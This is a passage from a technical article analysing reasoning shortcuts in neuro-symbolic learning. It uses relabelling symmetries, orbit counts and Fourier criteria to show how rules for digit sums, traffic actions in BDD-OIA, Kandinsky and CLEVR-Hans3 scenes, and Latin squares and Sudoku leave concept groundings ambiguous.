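With complete data, no relabelling of the digits preserves every sum, but many preserve one particular sum. The sum 5 has six solutions, from (0, 5) to (5, 0). Swapping 0 and 2 in the first position, and 5 and 3 in the second, exchanges (0, 5) and (2, 3) and leaves the other four solutions unchanged. A similar pair of swaps connects any two solutions, so all six form a single orbit. The same relabelling fails for the sum 6 because it turns (0, 6) into (2, 6), which sums to 8.

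Xu's matching-decomposition theorem covers all cases of this kind. It applies when we can divide the positions into blocks such that:

- within a block, the value at one position determines the values at all the others, and different values there lead to different values at each of the others;
- the blocks don't restrict one another;
- any remaining positions are free to take every value.

Under these conditions, all solutions form one orbit. To prove this, we permute the possible values of a block's leading position. Each of these values has exactly one matching value at every other position in the block, so we can permute the matching values in the same way. This maps solutions to solutions, and a suitable permutation turns any solution of the block into any other. The blocks are independent, so we can do this for each one separately, and the free positions allow every permutation.

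A sum *s* of two digits has one block, in which the first digit *t* determines the second as *s* − *t*. In Xu's computations, the solutions form a single orbit for all 17 sums that have more than one solution, which agrees with the theorem. The sums 0 and 18 have one solution each. The matching rule of CLE4EVR also fits the theorem, with one block each for colour, shape and material.

The theorem even applies to the three groundings of MNAdd-Half, where *t* determines the values for the images of 3 and 4, so Xu lists them as a single orbit with an unexplained share of 0%. But the positions here are kinds of image, and the theorem permutes the values separately for each kind. Each shortcut gives the same value to two kinds of image that the intended grounding keeps apart (2 and 4 in one, 1 and 3 in the other), which no single permutation in a shared output layer can do. Rewiring the network's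 outputs therefore can't turn the intended grounding into either shortcut, even though the unexplained share is 0%.

A shared classifier also changes the result for single sums. It applies the same permutation to both positions, so equal digits stay equal and (3, 3) can't become (2, 4). For each even sum from 2 to 16, the pair of equal digits forms one orbit and the remaining solutions form another. For these sums, the unexplained share is 2/*N*, where *N* is the number of solutions. This is 67% for the sums 2 and 16 and 22% for 8 and 10. The odd sums have no pair of equal digits and keep a single orbit.

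### The absorbing zero

Two digits can have 37 different products. Five of these (1, 25, 49, 64 and 81) have one solution each. The matching-decomposition theorem applies again to the other 31 non-zero products, since the first digit *t* in a solution for the product *p* determines the second as *p*/*t*. The product 12, for example, has the solutions (2, 6), (3, 4), (4, 3) and (6, 2), and separate permutations for the two positions connect all of them.

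The exception is 0, which is an absorbing element of multiplication: the product is 0 whatever the other factor is. A first digit of 0 therefore doesn't determine the second, and the theorem doesn't apply. Ten solutions have 0 as the first digit and ten have 0 as the second. Since (0, 0) belongs to both groups, the total is 19.

Xu shows that these solutions don't form one orbit by counting how many of them have each value at a given position. This count is called the value's degree. A symmetry $\sigma$ permutes the solutions, sending those with *v* at some position to exactly those with $\sigma(v)$ there, so *v* and $\sigma(v)$ must have the same degree. If all solutions formed one orbit, symmetries could map any value that occurs at a position to any other that occurs there, so all these values would have the same degree.

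In the first position, 0 has degree 10 and each other digit has degree 1. Every symmetry must therefore leave 0 unchanged there, and the same is true in the second position. The solution (0, 0) can't move, and a solution such as (0, 4) can only become another solution with a 0 first and a non-zero digit second. Any permutation of the non-zero digits preserves the product 0, so there are exactly three orbits:

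| Orbit | Number of solutions |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 |
| 0 first, a non-zero digit second | 9 |
| A non-zero digit first, 0 second | 9 |

The 19 solutions form 171 pairs. Each of the two larger orbits contains 36 of them, which leaves 99 pairs, or 57.89%, that no symmetry relates. If exchanges of positions also count as symmetries, the two larger orbits merge and the share of unrelated pairs drops to 18/171, about 11%. The solution (0, 0) still has an orbit coverage of zero.

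Equal degrees don't guarantee a single orbit. Each digit that occurs in a solution of the sum 6 has degree 1 in both positions, but a shared classifier can't map (3, 3) to any other solution.

As with XOR and "a or b", the unexplained share is a poor guide to how far a rule fixes the meanings of its concepts. With a separate permutation for each position, the share is 0% for both labels of the parity rule, which allows millions of groundings, and 57.89% for the product 0, although the product rule allows only one grounding. The 57.89% reflects isolated mistakes that a network can make without changing the label, and networks trained on products do make them.

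### What fixes the digits

Counting can also limit the symmetries of a whole rule. For each digit in a given position, we count how often each label occurs across the ten possible partners. A system-wide symmetry rearranges the partners but leaves the labels unchanged, so it can only map a digit to one with the same counts. If no two digits have the same counts, the identity is the only possible relabelling of that position.

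For the sum, each digit *a* produces a different list of labels, from *a* to *a* + 9. For the product, the largest label is 9*a*, which also differs for every digit. For parity, every digit produces five odd and five even sums, so there is no way to tell the digits apart using the records.

A rule can have ten different records with only two labels, such as yes or no for whether the sum is at least 10. The digit 0 never reaches 10, 1 reaches it only with 9, and each digit *a* reaches it with exactly *a* partners. The label therefore rules out every relabelling. It also rules out collapses, because two digits reported as the same value would need the same partners. Like any yes/no label for ten digits, it fails the condition of Wang and colleagues, so learning the digits from it requires unequal pairs in the data.

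The following counts are for a shared classifier and all 100 pairs, and they include the intended grounding:

| Label for two digits | One-to-one maps that preserve it | All maps that preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Their sum | 1 | 1 |
| Their product | 1 | 1 |
| Whether the sum is at least 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The last digit of the sum | 2 | 2 |
| Whether the product is odd | 14,400 | 9,765,625 |
| Whether the sum is odd | 28,800 | 19,531,250 |
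| Whether the product is 0 | 362,880 | 387,420,489 |

The last digit of the sum leaves more ambiguity than the yes/no label for sums of at least 10, even though it can take ten values. Without the carry, the digits form a cycle in which 0 follows 9, as in the modulo-3 rule, so the ends of the range no longer prevent a shift as they do for ordinary sums. A shared classifier can add 5 to every digit and drop any carry, because this changes the sum by 10 or not at all and leaves its last digit the same. The shift swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on, which is the same exchange that the missing pairs made possible in MNIST-EvenOdd.

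Different records are enough to fix the digits, but they aren't necessary. If the label is the last digit of the sum of three digits, every digit produces each label equally often, so all ten records are the same. But a shared classifier could only shift every digit by some *k*, which changes the sum by 3*k*. For *k* from 0 to 9, 3*k* is a multiple of 10 only when *k* = 0, so the third digit removes the ambiguity, just as a third bit does for XOR.

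## Traffic rules: negations, idle inputs and interchangeable causes

The driving tasks in rsbench use concepts that are either present or absent. The only nontrivial relabelling of such a concept's values is negation, which swaps present and absent. This makes the value symmetries of a traffic rule much easier to describe than those of a sum. In these tasks, a network can negate exactly one concept without changing any label. The best-known confusion, between pedestrians and red lights, does not involve negation.

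### Twenty concepts and four actions

BDD-OIA has 16,082 hand-annotated training photographs. SDD-OIA has 6,820 rendered training scenes and by default uses the same concepts, actions and rules. The labels mark which of four actions are right for each scene: stop, move forward, turn left and turn right.

Both data sets record 21 yes/no concepts, but one of them, "clear", depends on four others. The road is clear exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle. That leaves 20 free concepts, which Xu divides into three blocks:

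| Block | Concepts | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Green light, follow, red light, stop sign, car, person, rider, other obstacle | Stop, forward |
| Left | Left lane, left green light, left follow, no left lane, left obstacle, left solid line | Turn left |
| Right | The same six for the right side | Turn right |

("Follow" means that there is moving traffic to follow.)

Bortolotti and colleagues give the rules for the first block as implications:

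- A green light, "follow" or a clear road implies forward.
- A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle implies stop.
- Stop implies not forward.

Taken literally, these rules conflict. If there is a red light and the road is clear, the first rule demands forward and the second demands stop, which the third forbids in combination. The program that computes the labels therefore has to settle such cases. If stopping always had priority, only 4 of the 256 combinations in the first block would lead to "forward". Xu's counts imply that there are six. All six have a clear road, and the two extra ones must contain both a red and a green light, because Xu's results for scenes without that combination fit only four. The rule is then

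$$\text{stop} = \text{stop sign} \lor \text{obstacle} \lor (\text{red light} \land \lnot\,\text{green light})$$

This reconstruction assumes that an additional reason to stop never makes the car go. It reproduces all of Xu's solution counts and the ranges Xu reports after excluding impossible scenes.

The counts for the turns fit an equally simple rule. A left turn is permissible if at least one of the first three concepts in its block is present and all of the last three are absent. This holds for 7 of the 64 combinations, and the rule for right turns has the same form.

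In an example from Bortolotti and colleagues, the road ahead is clear and the light is green. The light for turning left is also green, but there is no left lane. On the right, there is a lane, a green light and traffic to follow. The car may move forward or turn right, but not left.

"Forward" is always the opposite of "stop", so only 8 of the 16 combinations of actions can occur, and all 8 do. For instance, the car may have to stop but still be free to turn left when an obstacle blocks only the road ahead.

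### Adding negations

We can write a negation of several concepts as a vector *a* of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each concept to negate. Negating the concepts turns the concept vector *c* into $c \oplus a$, where $\oplus$ adds position by position and 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. Applying *a* and then *b* has the same effect as applying $a \oplus b$, so if *a* and *b* both preserve every label, $a \oplus b$ does too.

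The label-preserving negations therefore form a linear subspace over the two-element field, whose only numbers are 0 and 1, with 1 + 1 = 0. A subspace is a set of vectors that contains the zero vector and all sums of its members. Every member is a sum of some of *d* independent members, so the subspace has $2^d$ members. For the XOR of four bits, the label-preserving negations are the eight that negate an even number of bits. Each is a sum of some of these three: negating bits 1 and 2, bits 2 and 3, and bits 3 and 4. Cryptographers have studied these subspaces as "linear structures" because a large one is a sign of weakness in a cipher component.

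The same argument applies to the solution set of a single label. Let *g* be the number of negations that preserve this set, including the identity, and *N* the number of solutions. Every orbit then has *g* members, so orbit coverage is the same for every solution, unlike when the product is 0. The unexplained share is 1 − (*g* − 1)/(*N* − 1).

Symmetries explain all alternatives when *N* = *g*. In that case, adding every member of the subspace to a single solution gives the whole solution set. Xu calls such a set an affine coset, which can be thought of as a shifted subspace. The "yes" set of two-bit XOR is an example, since adding (0, 0) and (1, 1) to (0, 1) gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Conversely, if the solution set is a shifted subspace, the members of that subspace preserve the set and connect all its solutions. Shifted subspaces are exactly the sets that systems of XOR equations can describe,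 so a yes/no rule has a share of zero only if such a system fully describes its solutions.

There is a quick way to show that a set is not a shifted subspace. If *s* is the shift and *u*, *v* and *w* belong to the subspace, then

$$(s \oplus u) \oplus (s \oplus v) \oplus (s \oplus w) = s \oplus (u \oplus v \oplus w)$$

so the sum of any three solutions must be a solution too. Take three scenes that differ only in what is on the road: a car, a person, or both. With no other reason to stop or go, the car must stop in all three. Their sum has neither a car nor a person, and its label is "forward". For the "forward" labels, take a clear road with no light, with only a green light, and with both lights. The sum has only a red light, so the car must stop. None of the eight labels therefore has a solution set that symmetries explain completely.

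### A test with parity functions

Fourier analysis gives a criterion for finding the label-preserving negations. For a yes/no label $\beta(c)$, let $F(c) = (-1)^{\beta(c)}$, which is 1 for "no" and −1 for "yes". Every such function has exactly one expansion

$$F(c) = \sum_T \hat F(T)\,\chi_T(c), \qquad \chi_T(c) = (-1)^{\sum_{i \in T} c_i}$$

where *T* runs over all sets of positions. The function $\chi_T$ depends only on whether the number of concepts present in *T* is even or odd.

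Negating a set of positions flips the sign of $\chi_T$ exactly when an odd number of them are in *T*. Because the expansion is unique, a negation preserves the label if and only if it negates an even number of positions in every set *T* with a nonzero coefficient. In linear algebra terms, these negations are the vectors orthogonal, modulo 2, to all such sets.

For the XOR of *a* and *b*, the expansion has a single term, $F = \chi_{\{a,b\}}$. Negating both bits changes two members of the set {*a*, *b*}, so it preserves the label. Negating only one bit does not. (The expansion of "*a* or *b*" contains separate terms for {*a*} and {*b*}, which excludes every negation.)

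The rule "*a* and (*a* or *b*)" is equivalent to *a* alone, because both parts are true if *a* is present and the first part is false if *a* is absent. Its expansion is therefore $F = \chi_{\{a\}}$. No term contains *b*, so we can negate *b* without changing the rule's output, even though the rule mentions *b*.

An input like *b*, whose value never affects the label, is idle. The criterion finds idle inputs directly, since an input is idle exactly when every set containing it has a coefficient of zero. Reading the rule's text isn't enough, because negating *b* here changes the part "*a* or *b*" but not the whole rule. Xu proves that joining two yes/no rules by "and" preserves their shared symmetries and can create new ones. In one example, the two rules have 64 and 8 symmetries, 8 of them shared, and the joint rule has 64.

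### Why only "follow" is idle

"Follow" disappears from the driving rules in the same way as *b*. The condition for moving forward is a green light, "follow" or a clear road. The car can avoid stopping only if there is no obstacle, and then the road is clear, so the condition is true with or without "follow". Xu proved this symbolically and also checked all $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 concept vectors. The sizes of the two objects in CLE4EVR are idle too, but they never appear in the rule.

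No other negation preserves all four actions. The explanation starts with monotone rules, in which adding a concept can change the label from "no" to "yes" but never the reverse. Xu proves that negating a set of inputs preserves such a rule only if all of those inputs are idle. Suppose that negating a set of inputs always preserves the label. For any scene, switching all these inputs off gives a lower version, and switching them all on gives an upper version. Negating the set turns the lower version into the upper one, so both have the same label. The original scene lies between them, so it must have that label too because the rule is monotone. The inputs in the set therefore never affect the label.

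The argument also works if some concepts can only push the label towards "no", because we can replace each with its negation. The traffic rules have this form. A red light can only favour stopping, a green light can only favour driving, and a solid line on the left can only prevent a left turn. In XOR, by contrast, each bit can push the label either way depending on the other bit, so negating both can preserve the label even though neither is idle.

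The group for each label also has only two members, the identity and the negation of "follow". Xu found this by exhaustive search, and the solution counts confirm it. The orbits have equal size, so *g* must divide the number of solutions. It must also be a power of two, and for each of the eight labels the number of solutions is twice an odd number, so *g* can't be larger than 2.

The symmetry in XOR leaves a detector two conventions that get the labels right, whereas any output works equally well for an idle input like "follow", including a probability of 0.37 for every image. The label probability doesn't depend on "follow", so its output unit receives no gradient from the labels, and a later task that uses "follow" would get an untrained signal.

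If the training data are complete and each concept has its own detector that responds only to that concept, the labels fix the 19 concepts other than "follow". This follows from the earlier argument that a collapse requires a symmetry. The detector for "follow" can still be right, reversed, always on or always off, so four groundings with definite values remain.

### Unexplained shares close to 100%

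With *g* = 2, the unexplained share is 1 − 1/(*N* − 1). Xu reports these values:

| Ahead | Permissible turns | Solutions per label | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | None | 812,250 | 99.9999% |
| Stop | One | 99,750 | 99.9990% |
| Stop | Both | 12,250 | 99.9918% |
| Forward | None | 19,494 | 99.9949% |
| Forward | One | 2,394 | 99.9582% |
| Forward | Both | 294 | 99.6587% |

The percentages depend only on *g* and *N*. Most of the variation comes from *N*, which counts how many combinations of concepts happen to have the same label. Even a group of 1,024 negations acting on about 812,000 solutions would leave 99.87% of pairs unexplained. The group order of 2 is more informative because it means the rule permits only one negation, and we can then ask which one it is.

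The unexplained share can even move in a misleading direction. Adding an irrelevant concept to the task, such as whether a billboard is visible, would double both *g* and *N*. For the last row of the table, the share would fall from 99.66% to 99.49%, although the rules would not constrain what the new concept means. Removing "follow", the only concept that the labels leave open when each concept has its own detector, would raise the share to 100% for every label.

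Xu also correctly notes that negating "follow" pairs up each label's solutions, so all eight labels have an even number of solutions and none has a unique one. Even without this pairing, the labels could not all have unique solutions, because the task has only eight labels for about a million concept vectors.

The stricter definition with one permutation for all positions doesn't help here. It would require negating all 20 concepts together. Xu tested this negation on the labels with the most and the fewest solutions, and it preserved neither solution set.

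### Pedestrians and red lights

The car must stop, and neither turn is permissible, both in a scene with only a person on the road and in one with only a red light. The two scenes' concept vectors differ in the "person" and "red light" positions, but the group can change only "follow". The vectors therefore lie in different orbits, and Xu counts this pair among the 99.9999% that no symmetry explains.

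This result depends on the definition, because value relabellings can't exchange positions. We need to check separately whether exchanging "person" and "red light" preserves the labels.

Neither red lights nor pedestrians affect the turns, so only "stop" and "forward" matter. If stopping has priority, a red light, a stop sign and each kind of obstacle are all sufficient reasons to stop, so exchanging any two of them preserves every label. Under the reconstructed rule, however, a green light cancels a red light but doesn't cancel a pedestrian. If a person stands in front of a green light on an otherwise empty road, the correct label is "stop". A network that exchanges the red-light and pedestrian concepts predicts a red light, a green light and no person, so the rules give "forward".

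| | Stopping has priority | Reconstructed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations ahead that lead to "forward" | 4 of 256 | 6 of 256 |
| Idle concepts | Green light, follow | Follow |
| Label-preserving negations, including the identity | 4 | 2 |
| Exchange of person and red light | Preserves all four actions | Changes the actions in 4 of 256 combinations |

The four combinations in the last row have a green light, either a person or a red light but not both, and no other reason to stop. "Follow" can be present or absent.

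Bortolotti and colleagues attribute the confusion to both concepts implying the correct action, "stop", in every training example. This is not quite enough for the exchange to go unnoticed, because the rules are applied to the concepts that the network outputs, and those must also lead to "stop". The exchange fits all the labels only if the training data contain no scenes in which the two concepts have different effects.

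A definition that allows concepts to exchange positions would therefore explain the confusion if stopping has priority, but not under the reconstructed rule. It would also cover many other confusions. A stop sign, a car, a person, a rider and any other obstacle have the same effect, so a network can permute these five concepts in 5! = 120 ways. It could label every person as a stop sign and vice versa without getting any action wrong. On each side of the car, the three concepts that enable a turn are also interchangeable, and so are the three that prevent it.

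Combining exchanges with negations gives an even stranger relabelling. The network can report a red light whenever there is no green light, and a green light whenever there is no red light. It then correctly identifies the light in every scene with exactly one of the two. It reports both lights when there are none, and none when there are both, but on an otherwise clear road all of these combinations mean "forward". Neither the exchange nor the negations alone would preserve the labels.

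Together, these relabellings form a group with

$$5! \times 2 \times 2 \times (3! \times 3!)^2 = 622{,}080$$

members, where the first factor of 2 comes from the two lights and the second from "follow". Whether a network can carry them out depends on its architecture. The DeepProbLog model that Bortolotti and colleagues trained on SDD-OIA computes its outputs from the same 512 features of the whole image, so rewiring its last layer is enough. If its starting weights and training satisfy the earlier assumptions, the chance of ending in the intended grounding is at most 1 in 622,080. Even this group doesn't relate a scene with only a person to a scene with only a red light, because it never changes how many of the five interchangeable concepts are present.

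*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) reduces BDD-OIA to six concepts, which makes the pedestrian and the red light fully interchangeable. The car goes if there is a green light or a clear path, and there is no red light, pedestrian, rider or vehicle ahead. These rules agree with the benchmark's stop labels in 97.1% of cases. Only three of the 64 concept vectors lead to "go". Since three is odd, the identity is the only label-preserving negation, and the unexplained share under negations is 100% for both labels. But the four reasons to stop are interchangeable, and so are the two reasons to go, which makes 4! × 2! = 48 exchanges. Confusing a pedestrian with a red light can thus be an exact symmetry in one version of the task but not in another, even though both use the same photographs.

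### Excluding impossible scenes

Many of the million concept vectors describe scenes that make little sense. Xu repeated the analysis without vectors that contain a red and a green light together, a lane that is both present and absent, or a green light for a turn without a lane for it. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) includes a similar constraint that red, amber and green can't occur together.

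The solution sets become 2.6 to 6.7 times smaller, but the unexplained shares still range from 96.97% to 99.9993%. The label that permits forward and both turns has the lowest share. It now has four possible combinations ahead and five on each side, which gives 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 solutions. With a group of four negations, the share is 1 − 3/99, or 96.97%.

The group has grown from two members to four because "green light" has become idle for the four "forward" labels. On a clear road without a stop sign, the car can move forward with no light, a green light, or both red and green lights. Excluding the last case leaves only scenes without a red light, where the green light makes no difference. For the "stop" labels, the group still has two members. Negating "green light" in a scene with a red light would produce the excluded combination, so it doesn't map the possible "stop" scenes to one another.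 Negating "follow" is still the only negation that works for all eight labels.

Xu searched only for negations of single concepts and their combinations. This search can't have missed anything for the "forward" labels, because each label now has four times an odd number of solutions and so can't have a group with more than four members.

The exclusion does not make pedestrians and red lights interchangeable under the reconstructed rule. A person in front of a green light is still a possible scene, and a network that exchanges the two concepts still gets it wrong. The network reports an impossible combination of lights for this scene, but that doesn't prevent the error, because the rules assign the combination a label anyway. A system that also rejected impossible reports would penalize this network more directly.

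The result is different for networks that merge the two concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe two such shortcuts for a simplified version of BDD-OIA. One network predicts a person whenever there is a person or a red light, and the other predicts a red light whenever there is either. With the reconstructed rule and no scenes that contain both lights, the first network gets every action right, because a red light and a person now both always mean "stop". The second network fails when there is a green light and a person on the road. It predicts both a red and a green light, and under the rules the car then drives on.

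So the labels can reveal the more dangerous of the two errors only if the training data include scenes with pedestrians, a green light and no other reason to stop. The ambulance from the earlier example would drive on towards pedestrians if it used the second network, and would stop at red lights it was allowed to cross if it used the first.

It is harder to say which scenes are impossible when the images are photographs rather than renderings. For example, a photograph of a junction can show a red light for one lane and a green light for another. *Soft Ontology Priors* also checked candidate constraints on the 21 original concepts against the annotations of BDD-OIA's test set, and found that the annotations supported none of them.

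## Visual reasoning rules: matching objects, patterns and grids

The traffic rules treat red and green lights differently, but the rules of many visual reasoning tasks treat all colours alike because they depend only on whether objects match. A network can learn from such rules to tell colours apart, but not which of them is red.

### Rules that only compare

Suppose a rule uses colours only in conditions of the form $c_i = c_j$ or $c_i \neq c_j$, where $c_i$ is the colour of object *i*. As in the earlier example with red, yellow and blue, applying the same permutation to every object's colour doesn't change whether these conditions hold, so all *q*! permutations of *q* colours are symmetries.

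Conversely, if every permutation of the colours preserves the labels, the label can depend only on which objects match. For example, a permutation that sends red to yellow and blue to red turns a scene coloured red, red, blue into one coloured yellow, yellow, red, so both scenes must have the same label. The same argument applies to any two scenes with the same pattern of matches. A more detailed label doesn't reduce the ambiguity if the details are still about matches. Even if the label listed whether each pair of objects has the same colour, all *q*! permutations would still preserve it.

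The matching rule of CLE4EVR, whose "yes" scenes form a single orbit, is a simple example. The default rule of Kand-Logic is more complicated. Each input contains several figures with three objects each, and the label is "yes" if all figures have the same number of different colours or the same number of different shapes. With three colours and three shapes, 3! × 3! = 36 relabellings preserve every label. The rule also treats colour and shape alike, so a network can report colours as shapes and shapes as colours, which doubles the number to 72. The DeepProbLog model that Bortolotti and colleagues trained computes both attributes from the same 128 features of an object, so changing its last layer is enough to swap them. Under the earlier assumptions about random starting weights, at most one run in 72 can end in the intended grounding. The model scored 0.87 on labels and 0.25 on concepts.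 Permutations aren't the only reason for the low concept score, because the model also merged concepts (its collapse score was 0.69).

To remove the ambiguity, a rule has to name at least *q* − 1 of the *q* values, because two values that it doesn't name can always swap. With three colours and three objects, the label "there are more red objects than yellow ones" is enough. Among scenes with a single colour, only the all-red one has the label "yes", so red has to stay red. One red object with two blue ones also gives "yes", while one red object with two yellow ones gives "no", so blue and yellow can't swap. For values with a natural order, such as sizes, the comparison "larger than" fixes all of them at once, as it does for digits.

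### One matching pair among three objects

Xu analyses a Kandinsky rule that concerns a single figure. Three objects each have one of three shapes and one of three colours. The label is "yes" if two objects have the same shape and colour and the remaining object has a different shape, whatever its colour. In symbols, with $s_i$ for shapes and $c_i$ for colours, the scene must satisfy one of three alternatives, or branches:

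- $c_1 = c_2$, $s_1 = s_2$ and $s_3 \neq s_1$
- $c_1 = c_3$, $s_1 = s_3$ and $s_2 \neq s_1$
- $c_2 = c_3$, $s_2 = s_3$ and $s_1 \neq s_2$

Each branch has nine choices for the matching pair, two for the odd object's shape and three for its colour. That makes 54 solutions per branch and 162 in total, since no scene satisfies two branches.

When every object has its own classifiers, relabelling values can change which two objects have the same shape. If the shapes are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the sum for three objects is a multiple of 3 when their shapes are all equal or all different, but not when exactly two are equal. Adding 1 to the first object's shape and subtracting 1 from the second's, modulo 3, preserves the sum modulo 3. But it turns (0, 0, 1) into (1, 2, 1), so the matching pair changes from objects 1 and 2 to objects 1 and 3. This relabelling would be a symmetry of the rule if all objects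 had the same colour. Xu's exhaustive search confirms that the three branches merge into one orbit when there is only one colour.

With three colours, the odd object's colour prevents this. If objects 1 and 2 match in a solution, varying the colour of object 3 gives three versions, all of them solutions. A symmetry that relabels each position separately turns these into three new solutions that again differ only in the colour of object 3, with each colour appearing once. The branch in which objects 1 and 3 match contains at most one of the new solutions, because it requires object 3 to have the colour of object 1. The same is true of the branch in which objects 2 and 3 match, so at least one of the three new solutions is in the original branch. Since that branch ignores the colour of object 3, it contains all three.

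Xu's Free Slot Lemma states this in general. Let the solution set consist of *r* separate branches $\Phi_1, \dots, \Phi_r$, and let *f* be a position with the set of values $S_f$. Write a concept vector as (*z*, *v*), where *v* is the value at *f* and *z* contains all the others. The lemma has three conditions:

- If (*z*, *v*) is in $\Phi_1$ for one value *v*, it is in $\Phi_1$ for every *v*.
- For each *z*, every other branch contains (*z*, *v*) for at most one *v*.
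- $|S_f| > r - 1$.

Then every symmetry maps $\Phi_1$ onto itself. A symmetry $\sigma$ sends (*z*, *v*) to $(z', \sigma_f(v))$, where $z'$ doesn't depend on *v*. As *v* varies, we get $|S_f|$ solutions with the same $z'$. The other branches can contain at most *r* − 1 of them, so at least one lies in $\Phi_1$, and by the first condition the rest do too. The same argument applies to the inverse of $\sigma$, so the map is onto.

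The condition on the number of values is sufficient but not necessary. With two colours, $|S_f|$ equals *r* − 1 and the lemma doesn't apply, but Xu found that the branches remain separate.

Xu uses the lemma to show that there are at least three orbits and finds the exact number by enumeration. The exact number can also be derived by hand. Every symmetry preserves the first branch, where objects 1 and 2 always match, so by the Forcing Lemma it must apply the same colour permutation and the same shape permutation to both objects. The second branch links objects 1 and 3 in the same way, so all three objects share their permutations and the group has 3! × 3! = 36 members. Shared permutations also preserve whether the odd object has the same colour as the pair. Each branch has 18 solutions where the colours are the same and 36 where they differ, and each of these sets is one orbit. The 162 solutions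 in the three branches therefore form six orbits.

| Permitted relabelling | Symmetries | Sizes of the orbits | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only | 36 | 36, 36, 36, 18, 18, 18 | 81.99% |
| Values and exchanges of objects | 216 | 108, 54 | 44.72% |

In the first row, symmetries relate 2,349 of the 13,041 pairs of solutions. For any single scene, they generate at most 35 of the 161 alternatives, or 21.7%. The second row applies to networks with interchangeable object slots. Exchanging objects connects the three branches, but it can't turn an odd object with the pair's colour into one with a different colour. The remaining 44.72% of pairs contain one scene of each kind.

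If the training data are complete and each classifier judges one attribute of one object, a network could merge two colours only if a symmetry swapped them for one object alone. No such symmetry exists, and only the 36 groundings in the orbit of the intended one remain. The unexplained pairs describe isolated errors, such as reporting a match between the wrong two objects in one scene.

Takemura and colleagues examine a smaller Kandinsky task with eight network outputs and two figures of two objects each. They count 3,455 one-to-one shortcuts, so there are 3,456 valid groundings including the intended one. If these formed a single orbit under permutations of the eight labels, their number would divide 8! = 40,320, but it doesn't. Value symmetries therefore can't explain all the shortcuts. Missing data may account for some of them, because this encoding represents the whole rule with two synthetic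 samples.

### When alternatives are exchangeable

Rules that offer alternatives seemed to leave much of the ambiguity unexplained. Besides Kandinsky, Xu tested 36 random logical formulas. All had more than one orbit, and the unexplained share averaged 94.55%. Xu therefore predicted the same result for the three classes of CLEVR-Hans3, a data set of rendered scenes that Stammer and colleagues published in 2021. Each class requires two particular objects, and in Xu's version a scene has two object slots. The objects can fill the slots in either order, which gives two branches.

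| Class | Required objects | Solutions | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A large cube and a large cylinder | 512 | 0% |
| 1 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | 256 | 75.29% |
| 2 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | 8 | 0% |

The prediction failed for classes 0 and 2. These were the only failures among the 15 predictions that Xu recorded before measuring. (The records are comments in the released scripts, without an independent timestamp.)

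In class 0, swapping "cube" and "cylinder" for both objects turns a scene with the cube in slot 1 into one with the cube in slot 2. The rule doesn't restrict colours or materials, so relabelling them separately for each slot can turn any scene in a branch into any other in that branch. In class 2, swapping large with small and blue with yellow at the same time turns each branch into the other.

Xu turned this observation into a theorem. All solutions form a single orbit if symmetries connect all solutions within one branch and, for every other branch, some symmetry maps the first branch onto it. To get from one solution to another, we map the starting solution to the first branch, move within that branch, and then map the result to the target's branch.

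Class 1 doesn't meet the conditions because the cube must be metal, while the sphere can be metal or rubber. When the cube is in slot 1, the material in slot 1 is fixed and the material in slot 2 is free, and the reverse holds when the cube is in slot 2. No permutation turns one fixed value into two possible values, so the branches can't change places. A symmetry also can't change the sphere's material, because it would have to swap metal and rubber in that slot, which would turn the metal cube into a rubber one whenever the cube is there. This leaves four orbits of 64 solutions each, which gives a share of 1 − 63/255 = 75.29%, in agreement with the measured value.

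The failed predictions show that the effect of an "or" in a rule depends on whether relabelling values can exchange the alternatives. In Kandinsky, the alternatives differ in which objects match, so connecting them requires an exchange of positions. In classes 0 and 2, they differ in which values the slots contain.

Although the label for class 0 has an unexplained share of 0%, a network that learns from it alone can classify every cube as a cylinder and every cylinder as a cube. The label for class 1 has the highest unexplained share of the three, but it determines all three shapes, both sizes and both materials if the data are complete and the network classifies each attribute separately. Only the colours, which its rule does not mention, remain ambiguous.

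The three labels together remove even more ambiguity. Class 1 rules out swapping cube with cylinder or large with small. Blue and yellow could be swapped only if large and small were swapped too, so class 2 now fixes both colours. The other six colours remain interchangeable because no class mentions them, which leaves 6! = 720 permutations if one classifier predicts the colours of both objects. Adding classes that name five of these six colours in different roles would remove the remaining ambiguity.

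The 0% for class 0 also depends on using separate classifiers for each slot. Shared classifiers preserve whether the two objects have the same colour and whether they have the same material. This splits the 512 solutions into four orbits and raises this figure to about 61%. The free sizes in CLE4EVR had the same effect.

### Latin squares and Sudoku

A Latin square is a grid in which every value appears exactly once in each row and column. Sudoku adds the same requirement for square blocks. Both rules are long lists of conditions joined only by "and", each requiring two cells to differ. Most pairs of solutions to either rule are still unrelated.

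An orbit can't have more members than the symmetry group, so solutions that outnumber the symmetries can't form a single orbit. To use this bound, we need to know the size of the group. If each of the nine cells of a 3 × 3 grid could have its own permutation, there would be 6⁹ = 10,077,696 relabellings, far more than the 12 solutions. Xu's recorded prediction assumed that all cells share one permutation, and Xu supplied a proof later.

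The proof extends the Forcing Lemma to grids. Two cells in the same row always differ, and every pair of different values occurs there in some solution, so by the lemma the two cells must share a permutation. The same is true for columns. Rows and columns connect the whole grid, so all cells share one permutation, and a grid with *n* values has exactly *n*! value symmetries. Every complete grid contains all the values, so any permutation except the identity changes it, and every orbit has *n*! members.

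| Grid | Solutions | Symmetries | Orbits | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 Latin square | 12 | 6 | 2 | 54.55% |
| 4 × 4 Sudoku | 288 | 24 | 12 | 91.99% |
| 4 × 4 Latin square | 576 | 24 | 24 | 96.00% |

A single row of three different values has six solutions and six symmetries, so its solutions form one orbit. Additional rows and columns create arrangements that can't be turned into one another by renaming values. For the 3 × 3 squares, swapping the second and third rows connects the two orbits, but a network that reads each cell at a fixed place in the image can't swap the rows.

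There are about 6.67 × 10²¹ completed 9 × 9 Sudoku grids but only 9! = 362,880 ways to relabel the digits, so these symmetries leave almost 100% of the grids unexplained. That large unexplained share doesn't make the digits any more ambiguous than the relabellings alone do.

### Sudoku boards with a valid or invalid label

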